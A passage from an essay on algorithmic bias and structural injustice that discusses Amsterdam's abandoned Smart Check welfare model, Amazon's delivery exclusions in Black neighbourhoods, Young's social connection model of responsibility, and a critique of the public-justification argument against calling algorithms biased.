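The model also flagged more people for investigation than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved it. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold, but has no simple explanation for the reversal in bias.

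Chance may be part of the explanation. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. The women's rate is about 22 per cent higher, but the difference is only 18 people, and chance alone could quite easily produce it. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, the same percentage gap would be harder to attribute to chance.

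The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam states that the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the model as biased and no more effective than caseworkers. The journalists' account is more convincing on performance, because they published detailed results from tests the city ran for them. The city may be right to call the bias analysis inconclusive for some of the group differences.

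Either way, officials could not rule out discrimination. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council supported the decision in April 2024. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

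*Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, marks the model as "out of use". The entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model chooses cases better than staff and treats most groups more equally, but does not explain why the city stopped using it.

### Was it worth trying?

There is a good case for the experiment. Amsterdam tested the model before using it, gave outsiders unusual access and stopped when the results were disappointing. Rotterdam, by comparison, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam also learned that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, argues that a city can find a better method only through trial and error and has to accept some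 mistakes.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project was wrong from the start. He warned that correcting a bias against migrants in general might leave one against migrant women, or migrant women in certain districts. He also questioned whether a city may use past data to judge future behaviour that nobody can predict. That objection fits COMPAS better than Smart Check, which estimated whether an application already on file contained mistakes. His more practical objection was that the city had not shown it needed the model enough to justify the risk, and this is harder to answer.

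If the city's own figures are right, and caseworkers flag 70 of every 1,000 applicants when slightly more than half of those 70 have done nothing wrong, a perfect model would spare about 40 people a needless investigation. It might also find some mistakes that caseworkers miss, but the city would have to score all 1,000 applicants. Some people might accept this because an investigation can delay money a family needs for food, but the Participation Council, whose members had more to lose from either method, did not accept it.

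Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that had fallen behind the cost of living and rules that made recipients document every change in their lives. The city partly agreed about these problems. A spokesperson told the journalists that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". Smart Check could not have changed that law, so it fits Narayanan's picture of a bandage. But the city had no power to change the law either, and nothing in the story shows that Smart Check delayed a change.

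The pilot's failure is weak evidence about what a better model could do, because the city had only 3,400 training cases and unreliable labels. A modern system might well outperform the city's caseworkers. That would answer the complaint about accuracy, but not the council's complaint that it had no power to refuse.

### When to refuse

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines abandonment as a decision from above to stop developing or using a harmful system, usually after calls from below. Smart Check fits this definition well. Unlike repair, abandonment ends a type of automation instead of improving it. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) also discusses "algorithmic resignation", a proposal that institutions should, under certain conditions, deliberately retire systems already in use.

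Several works suggest what those conditions might be:

- The system doesn't work. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) criticises the common assumption that an AI system can already do its job and only needs to become fairer.
- Another response would deal better with the cause. Mirsch and colleagues want developers to begin by asking what causes the problem and whether a community could solve it without an algorithm.
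- The system does harm that its owners can't correct. Mirsch and colleagues recommend testing it in varied conditions, listening to the people it affects, and updating or withdrawing it if they find harm.
- The people affected can't challenge the system or share in decisions about it. Naudts argues that such discussions must allow for the conclusion that nobody should build it.

By the journalists' account, Smart Check met the first condition, and it may well have met the second. It is uncertain whether it met the third, because the team never got its extra year. On the fourth, according to the register, different employees checked each flag, investigated the case and made the final decision. Applicants were therefore probably no worse protected than before, but they had no effective say in whether the city would score them.

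Other proposals put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* reports a study of "predictive optimization", the use of machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them. Wang and colleagues concluded that people should presume such systems are illegitimate. That presumption is broad enough to count against Los Angeles's homelessness programme, which uses predictions to offer people help they can decline. The presumption seems more reasonable where a high score leads to an investigation or jail.

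Outside groups disagree about using algorithms for welfare decisions. Amnesty International opposes any use of AI by public bodies for such decisions, while the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit would allow profiling under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as sex. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts calls the choice difficult, noting that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. She suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place. For example, a city could simplify its forms or check figures with applicants before paying them.

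Relational equality isn't always a reason to reject an algorithm. Mirsch and colleagues describe a proposal, based on Anderson's work, for "affirmative algorithms" that would adjust pretrial scores to improve Black defendants' access to justice. They also think algorithms can reveal discrimination that officials have overlooked.

### What refusal leaves in place

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it returned to caseworkers whose decisions it had already found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*,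 a letter to the city council, also describes an outside inquiry into an anonymous report of racism in the welfare department.

This objection is strong against anyone who thinks they can avoid complicity by refusing the system. It is weaker against van der Vliet, who agreed that the old process discriminated and said the Participation Council had always said so. The caseworkers' bias also does not show that the city should have kept the model, which had similar biases in the pilot and sent more people for investigation.

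The city could correct its caseworkers without scoring applicants. It has already compared caseworkers' flags with investigators' findings, and could do so every year. To learn about mistakes that caseworkers miss, it would also have to examine a small random sample of unflagged applications, which would inconvenience some people who had done nothing wrong.

De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. This would lead to an offer of money rather than suspicion, but it would require the same kind of search through people's records as Los Angeles's homelessness programme.

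## Who owes repair and who may demand it

Amsterdam could end Smart Check because the city built and ran the system. Deciding who should act is harder when a private company adds a little to an injustice that governments, banks and landlords created long before. In 2016 Amazon chose areas for free same-day delivery based on cost and demand, and in several American cities it largely left out Black neighbourhoods.

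### A hole in the map of Boston

Amazon offered same-day delivery throughout Greater Boston except in three postcodes in Roxbury, a mostly Black neighbourhood. WBUR's *How To Teach Ethics To Algorithms* (2016) notes that areas with the service surrounded the neighbourhood. MIT Technology Review (2016) summarised a Bloomberg analysis that found similar gaps in several cities, including New York, where the Bronx went without the service. Prime members in the excluded areas paid the same $99 a year as members elsewhere.

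An Amazon spokesman said the company looked first for postcodes with many Prime members, according to GeekWire. Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon had considered race. But people have less reason to join Prime where it offers less, so an area that Amazon leaves out may keep looking like a weak market.

About a week after the analysis came out, Amazon agreed to serve Roxbury. *Amazon Prime Relents on Same-Day Delivery to Roxbury* (Darrow, 2016) describes the company as apparently bowing to criticism. Narayanan calls the original policy unjust because it perpetuated old inequalities, but that doesn't settle how much Amazon has to do about those inequalities.

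Suppose a city has 100,000 Prime members, and 5,000 of them live in an area where same-day delivery costs $60 more per member each year than elsewhere. Serving them would cost an extra $300,000 a year, or $3 for each member in the city, which seems modest. But supermarkets, insurers and broadband companies may also face higher costs in that area for the same historical reasons. Some might leave the city if they had to absorb all of those costs, but if they absorb none, residents will keep bearing the costs of a history they didn't choose.

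### Responsibility without fault

Courts usually assign responsibility by liability, which means finding someone who caused a harm and was at fault, and making that person pay. Young thought this was right for wrongdoers such as a landlord who lies to a tenant, but of little use when thousands of people produce a harm together while following the rules. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) lists the excuses that Young thought liability leaves open. People can plead ignorance, blame their employer, or say that competition gives them no choice.

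Young therefore added a "social connection model" of responsibility. In this model, people who pursue their goals through a shared system of cooperation and competition, such as a housing market, help to produce its results, even if they do nothing wrong. If those results are unjust, participants share a responsibility to change the system.

This responsibility concerns what people should do from now on, and doesn't imply that they deserve punishment. Because hardly anyone can change a structure alone, people meet it mainly by acting with others. Young thought the victims share this responsibility too. Sandy, for example, has a strong reason to want cheaper flats and knows how the housing market treats people like her, although she would need help from people with more money and time.

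Responsibility is shared but not equal. Young proposed four considerations for working out what each person or organisation should do:

- Power is how much influence they have over the unjust process.
- Privilege is how much they gain from it. People who gain a lot can usually give something up without hardship.
- Interest is how much they have to gain from changing it or keeping it.
- Collective ability is how easily they can act with others, for example through a union or a professional body they already belong to.

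The hospital risk score that predicted spending instead of illness is a good case to try them on.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Chooses the target for every customer | Earns money from the tool | Mixed, since it has both a reputation and a product to protect | Can work with researchers and hospitals |
| Hospital | Decides whether and how to use the scores | Saves staff time | Mixed, since sicker patients need more care | Can press the manufacturer jointly with other hospitals |
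| Health department | Can set rules for every hospital | Gains little directly | Depends on the government in office | Already deals with all of them |
| Doctor who uses the scores | Can recommend a sick patient with a low score | Saves a little time | Wants patients to get well, but is busy | Belongs to a professional association |

On this account the manufacturer should change the target, as it tried to do with Obermeyer's team, and hospitals should check the scores against patients' actual illnesses. The health department could require these checks. A doctor can't redesign the tool but can report patients whose scores look wrong and ask colleagues whether they have seen the same thing. The patients the tool passed over had the greatest interest in change but almost no way to pursue it, because they couldn't see how the tool ranked other people. It would be unreasonable to expect them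 to organise before someone with access to the data told them what was happening.

Young offered no formula for combining the four considerations, which can conflict and don't determine how much anyone owes. Amazon has more power than a corner shop and gains more from delivering parcels, so it should do more for Roxbury, but whether it should accept an extra cost of $3 or $30 per member remains open. The kidney network could determine how much it owed only because each patient had lost a measurable amount of time to its formula.

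### From research funding to data labelling

Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, apply Young's model to medical AI. They treat AI bias as a kind of structural injustice. It arises when an AI system, combined with other features of society, makes existing inequalities worse, so that some groups carry burdens they don't deserve and others get benefits they haven't earned. By this definition, a system can be biased even if it has no technical error and nobody has done anything wrong.

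An algorithmic system goes through four stages: choosing a problem, collecting data, building and testing the algorithm, and putting it to use. Injustice can begin before an engineer writes any code. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects White people, gets 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is about equally severe and mostly affects Black people. Developers also need digital records, which are more common in rich countries, so they tend to choose problems that rich countries have.

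A fairness test on the finished product would miss all of this. A model that detected cystic fibrosis equally well in every patient could pass even if nobody had built one for sickle cell anaemia. Lin and Chen conclude that responsibility extends well beyond software engineers, and that everyone who takes part in the unjust structure should act collectively to reform it. They make recommendations for people in different positions. Their conclusion seems right about funding, which an engineer can't redistribute by adjusting a model.

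Buddeberg focuses more on how people notice such a gap. She draws on the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that members of a community share responsibility for discovering common problems, discussing them, and making sure someone works on them. This responsibility includes justifying one's actions to the people they affect. Hospitals and welfare offices often put a human reviewer in charge of an automated decision so that someone can provide this justification. But a reviewer who can't understand how a system reached its result can't justify that result, and can at best explain why the hospital or office uses the system.

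She also extends the question to the people who make AI possible. *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a field study by Muldoon, Graham and Cant, describes workers who label training data on very short contracts, for pay at or below subsistence level. Many are in East Africa and South-East Asia. Users benefit from this cheap labour, so under Young's model they share some responsibility for it, though few know that it exists. Muldoon, Graham and Cant look to the workers to lead the resistance through cross-border unions, and want civil society to press politicians for stricter regulation of AI companies. Buddeberg would add higher taxes, and argues that the duty to resist injustice doesn't depend mainly on the chance of success.

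Buddeberg's starting thesis, that the spread of AI does nothing to reduce existing injustice and often makes it much worse, is too sweeping. Obermeyer's retrained model is a counterexample, and Buddeberg later allows that AI does not lead to injustice in every case. The argument about responsibility does not depend on this thesis. People who could use an algorithm to reduce an injustice but neglect to do so also bear some responsibility.

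### What happens to blame

If everyone is responsible for a structural injustice, a powerful company can join a working group, publish some principles and say it has done its share. Martha Nussbaum raised a related worry in the foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice*. Someone who keeps failing to act on a responsibility must at some point become guilty of that failure, so responsibility can't stay purely forward-looking for long.

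McKeown responds by restoring blame for those with the power to change things. When an injustice is avoidable or deliberate, powerful agents who could remedy it but don't are morally responsible for its continuation, and others may hold them to account. Ordinary participants usually have only the kind of responsibility Young described, and one of the best ways to meet it is to put pressure on the powerful.

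This answer fits Amazon's later conduct. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8* announced a lawsuit over two mostly Black ZIP codes in Washington. It alleged that since 2022 Amazon had secretly excluded them from its fastest delivery service while charging about 48,000 Prime members there full price. In ABC News' *Lawsuit*, an Amazon spokesperson replied that the company always told customers when to expect their orders and had offered to work with the attorney general on reducing crime in those areas.

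In 2016 Amazon could perhaps have said that it hadn't noticed its delivery areas excluding Black neighbourhoods. By 2022 it knew this could happen, and it had shown in Boston that it could serve such a neighbourhood when it chose to. That makes the exclusion avoidable in McKeown's sense, unless the danger to drivers was serious and Amazon had no reasonable way to reduce it. In that case, part of the responsibility would pass to the city, which has more power over crime. Either way, Amazon is to blame at most for its own exclusions, since it couldn't have ended segregation.

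Amazon settled the case in October 2026 for $8.25 million, according to *DC AG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026). It had stopped excluding the two areas that April. Members get back $7.25 million of the total, nearly half of the fees they paid during the exclusion. But the District had sued for deception under consumer protection law, so the case addressed the concealment and left open whether the exclusion itself was unjust. Under the settlement, Amazon can still exclude an area in future if it gives customers the information they need to decide about Prime.

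### The case against calling algorithms biased

Amazon's critics in 2016 assumed that they were entitled to demand a change. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, argue that many demands of this kind are illegitimate. Their argument, published in the journal *Bioethics* in November 2025, has five steps:

1. To call an algorithm biased, in a setting where one is trying to get others to act, is to make a moral demand. Someone must improve the algorithm, limit its use or compensate its victims.
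2. People may back a moral demand with power only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. This is the requirement of public justification.
3. The usual accounts of bias assume that inequality is bad in itself, which a reasonable person can deny.
4. They also assume that every action that contributes to a structural injustice is wrong, which a reasonable person can deny too.
5. So it is wrong to use power to impose these accounts of bias on others.

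"Power" here includes laws, official guidelines, ethics committee decisions, activism and social media campaigns. Even confronting a chief executive in a restaurant about her company's algorithm would count. Philosophical debate does not count, nor does the chief executive's own decision to stop using the algorithm.

The second step rests on an idea about equality. If someone has the same evidence as their critics, reasons flawlessly, cares about morality and still disagrees, a critic who insists is only pushing that person around. If the person had made a mistake, the critic would be reminding them of reasons they ought to accept. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that where several reasonable theories conflict, the least demanding one should take precedence.

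They open with a bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority, and so adds to racial inequality in wealth. The difference in lending disappears among people with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Discrimination in schools, housing and work has left the minority worse off on all four, and its members are less likely to repay. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because its predictions are accurate, while others would call it biased because it makes an unjust inequality worse, and could cite Hellman's principle against compounding injustice.

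### Eye tests and concert tickets

To support the third step, Muralidharan and colleagues imagine an algorithm that screens people with diabetes for eye damage. Trained staff detect 90 per cent of serious cases. The algorithm detects 97 per cent in an ethnic group called M and 100 per cent in everyone else. An egalitarian objects to the new gap. But both groups do better than before, and someone who thinks justice requires only that everyone has enough may not object. If the algorithm detected only 89 per cent of cases in group M, using it for that group would fall below the standard of care and would be objectionable under every reasonable theory of justice.

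The fourth step is that an action can add to an injustice without being wrong. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* gives the example of the singer Taylor Swift. If prejudice about race, looks and sexuality has helped her career, her concerts increase some unjust inequalities, but it is hard to believe that she acts wrongly by selling tickets. Young would agree, since nobody in Sandy's story needs to do anything wrong for the injustice to arise.

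In a second version of the screening example, members of group M are at least 20 per cent of people with diabetes but only 7.3 per cent of those whom staff refer to a specialist. Discrimination has pushed many of them into insecure work, and they can't afford time off for screening. Before the clinic uses the algorithm, 73 of every 1,000 people referred belong to group M. For every 1,000 people referred before, the clinic now refers about 79 from group M and 1,030 others, so the group's share falls to 7.1 per cent even though more of its members get help. A reasonable person could think the clinic does nothing wrong by using the algorithm, because it isn't a clinic's job to end discrimination at work.

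Muralidharan and colleagues propose a narrower definition. An algorithm is biased against a group if and only if:

- it is less accurate for that group than for others;
- its use violates distributive justice even by the most permissive standard that is reasonable; and
- nobody could reasonably deny that the violation came about in a way that involves its users shirking their responsibilities.

The bank's algorithm is not biased on this definition if it predicts repayment equally well for both groups.

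### How well the premises hold up

Muralidharan and colleagues are mostly right that "biased" is an accusation in ordinary use. But an accusation can imply a reason to act without implying a decisive one. Someone who says that the bank's algorithm adds to an injustice might want the bank to look for a better predictor, or just to explain itself. These demands are smaller than an order to lend, and harder to reject reasonably. A critic can also report the disparity and argue separately about what the bank should do, which is often clearer.

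The second premise is broader than the usual principle, which Barrett and Schmidt, in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, present as a limit on what states may do. Muralidharan and Schaefer had earlier argued for a version covering ethics committees, in *Institutional Review Boards and Public Justification*. That extension is easy to understand because a committee can stop a researcher's study. A protester outside Amazon's offices has no such power over the company's deliveries. Holm (2025), in *Policing the borders of bioethics*, suggests that the principle's scope has arguably changed as bioethicists adopted it from political philosophy.

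Many philosophers find the requirement too strict even for states. According to Garofalo's *How to Not Go All-In on Public Justification*, they think there is some reason for laws to be publicly justified, but other reasons can outweigh it. On that view, the objections some reasonable people would have to a rule for the bank count against it, but the injustice of having no rule could outweigh them.

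The third premise is true of some accounts of bias, including those that treat any gap between groups as wrong. It is less true of Young's account of structural injustice, which is about domination and deprivation. A person can object to Sandy's homelessness, or to the ruin of the Dutch parents, without thinking that equality matters for its own sake. Muralidharan and colleagues note that classical liberals support some protection against private domination. They also accept that a libertarian could call today's inequality unjust where it stems from slavery and from laws that kept Black people out of markets. So even a libertarian might regard the inequality in the bank's city as unjust. The bank escapes the charge of bias mainly because its predictions are accurate and because correcting the injustice may not be its job.

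Contributing to an injustice isn't always wrong, as the fourth premise states, but this is no objection to the social connection model, which includes the same claim. Young would say that the clinic does nothing wrong by using the algorithm but still has a responsibility to help change the conditions that keep group M away. For instance, it could offer evening screening or press the health ministry to pay for mobile clinics. Muralidharan and colleagues would allow people to recommend such steps to the clinic, but not to force them on it if it could reasonably disagree.

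Their definition also has a technical problem. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and half of each group could do it well. The employer uses a test that has nothing to do with the work.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 80 | 40 |
| Able applicants who pass | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Unable applicants who fail | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

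The test is equally inaccurate for both groups, so it isn't biased under a definition based on overall accuracy. But it rejects 20 per cent of the able applicants in Group A and 60 per cent in Group B. Muralidharan and colleagues regard such hiring practices as wrong because they exclude one group more than the other without finding better workers. They could fix the definition by counting each type of error separately, but they would then have to choose which errors matter, the question that divided ProPublica and Northpointe.

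### Does the status quo need justifying too?

The rule that the least demanding theory wins is not neutral, because which theory is least demanding depends on whose burdens one counts. A theory that places few duties on the bank leaves rejected applicants to bear the effects of discrimination. The bank also relies on state power, since courts enforce its contracts and the police can remove a borrower after foreclosure. If reasonable people disagree about whether a lender may hold the effects of injustice against its victims, then a law that allows the practice seems to need justifying as much as a law that forbids it.

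In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) argues that those who make decisions with an algorithm owe a justification to the people they decide about, and uses the ideal of public reason to work out which principles that justification may appeal to.

Muralidharan and colleagues could answer that a bank which refuses a loan demands nothing of the applicant, while a regulator who orders the bank to lend does make a demand. This is a fair reply for a private lender with competitors. It is weaker where most lenders rely on the same score, because an applicant rejected by one has nowhere else to borrow. It doesn't work for a court that jails a defendant or a welfare office that demands bank statements. In those cases the state is making the demands, and on Muralidharan and colleagues' own principle it should have to justify them first.

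Their argument therefore seems to support Amsterdam's Participation Council. The council had no power over the city, which had a great deal of power over people on benefits. If a reasonable person could object to the city scoring all its applicants to find a few mistakes, then the city, rather than the council, needed a better argument.

### How much disagreement is reasonable?

Muralidharan and colleagues set a high bar for what counts as reasonable disagreement, partly to avoid condemning most existing laws. They argue that people cannot reasonably reject some vaccine mandates, because even a libertarian who reasons well must accept limits on endangering others. They also think it unreasonable to hold that an employer does nothing wrong by racially discriminating, since discrimination disrespects and harms people.

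But if only flawless reasoning counts, it is hard to know which disagreements would survive. Libertarians and egalitarians might still disagree after considering every argument, or one side might give way. To show that egalitarianism is open to reasonable doubt, Muralidharan and colleagues mainly cite familiar objections, such as levelling down, which they admit aren't decisive. This is a lower standard than the one they use for vaccines. Many contested laws would fail it, probably including disparate-impact rules that went beyond the most indefensible practices. Nobody has yet shown that demands based on equality fail the higher standard. Muralidharan and colleagues concede in their conclusion that the reasonableness of any theory of justice would have to be shown.

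The requirement may also not meet its own standard, because an ethics committee that refused to hear complaints of bias unless they met the narrow definition would be using power on the basis of a principle that many reasonable philosophers reject.

Some demands meet almost any standard, however strict. Libertarians count deception among the few wrongs that justify force, so even they could accept the Washington settlement. But by that standard, Washington's lawyers would have had little basis for objecting if Amazon had announced the exclusion openly.

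### Leaving it to a vote

Narayanan would leave the question of Amazon's delivery areas to democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections. He thinks fairness researchers have mostly avoided trying to change people's minds, and reports that some consider persuasion too slow for groups that have already waited so long.

Public justification requires that everyone be able to accept the result, whereas a vote requires only that everyone have a say in it. A vote therefore needn't favour the policy that requires the least of people. It can also make the question easier to answer. Narayanan draws on a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that people can't rank values such as liberty and security in the abstract and discover their priorities only by comparing particular policies. Many people who couldn't say what level of racial disparity is acceptable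 in general could say whether they would pay $3 a year so that Amazon served the whole city.

A majority might well vote against repair. Narayanan cites survey evidence that redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States. In the invented city, 95,000 members already have same-day delivery and 5,000 don't, so the 5,000, who have the most at stake, would lose if everyone voted out of self-interest. Roxbury didn't have to win a vote, because a published map and a week of criticism were enough to get Amazon to extend the service. On the view of Muralidharan and colleagues, that pressure could count as authoritarian. If so, it was a very mild form, since Amazon remained free to refuse.

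Groups that expect to be outvoted need protection that doesn't depend on a majority or on bad publicity. A guaranteed minimum is a good candidate because egalitarians, classical liberals and people who care only that everyone has enough could all support one, though a strict libertarian would object to the taxes. Housing, basic income support and medical care are much stronger candidates for inclusion than same-day parcel delivery.
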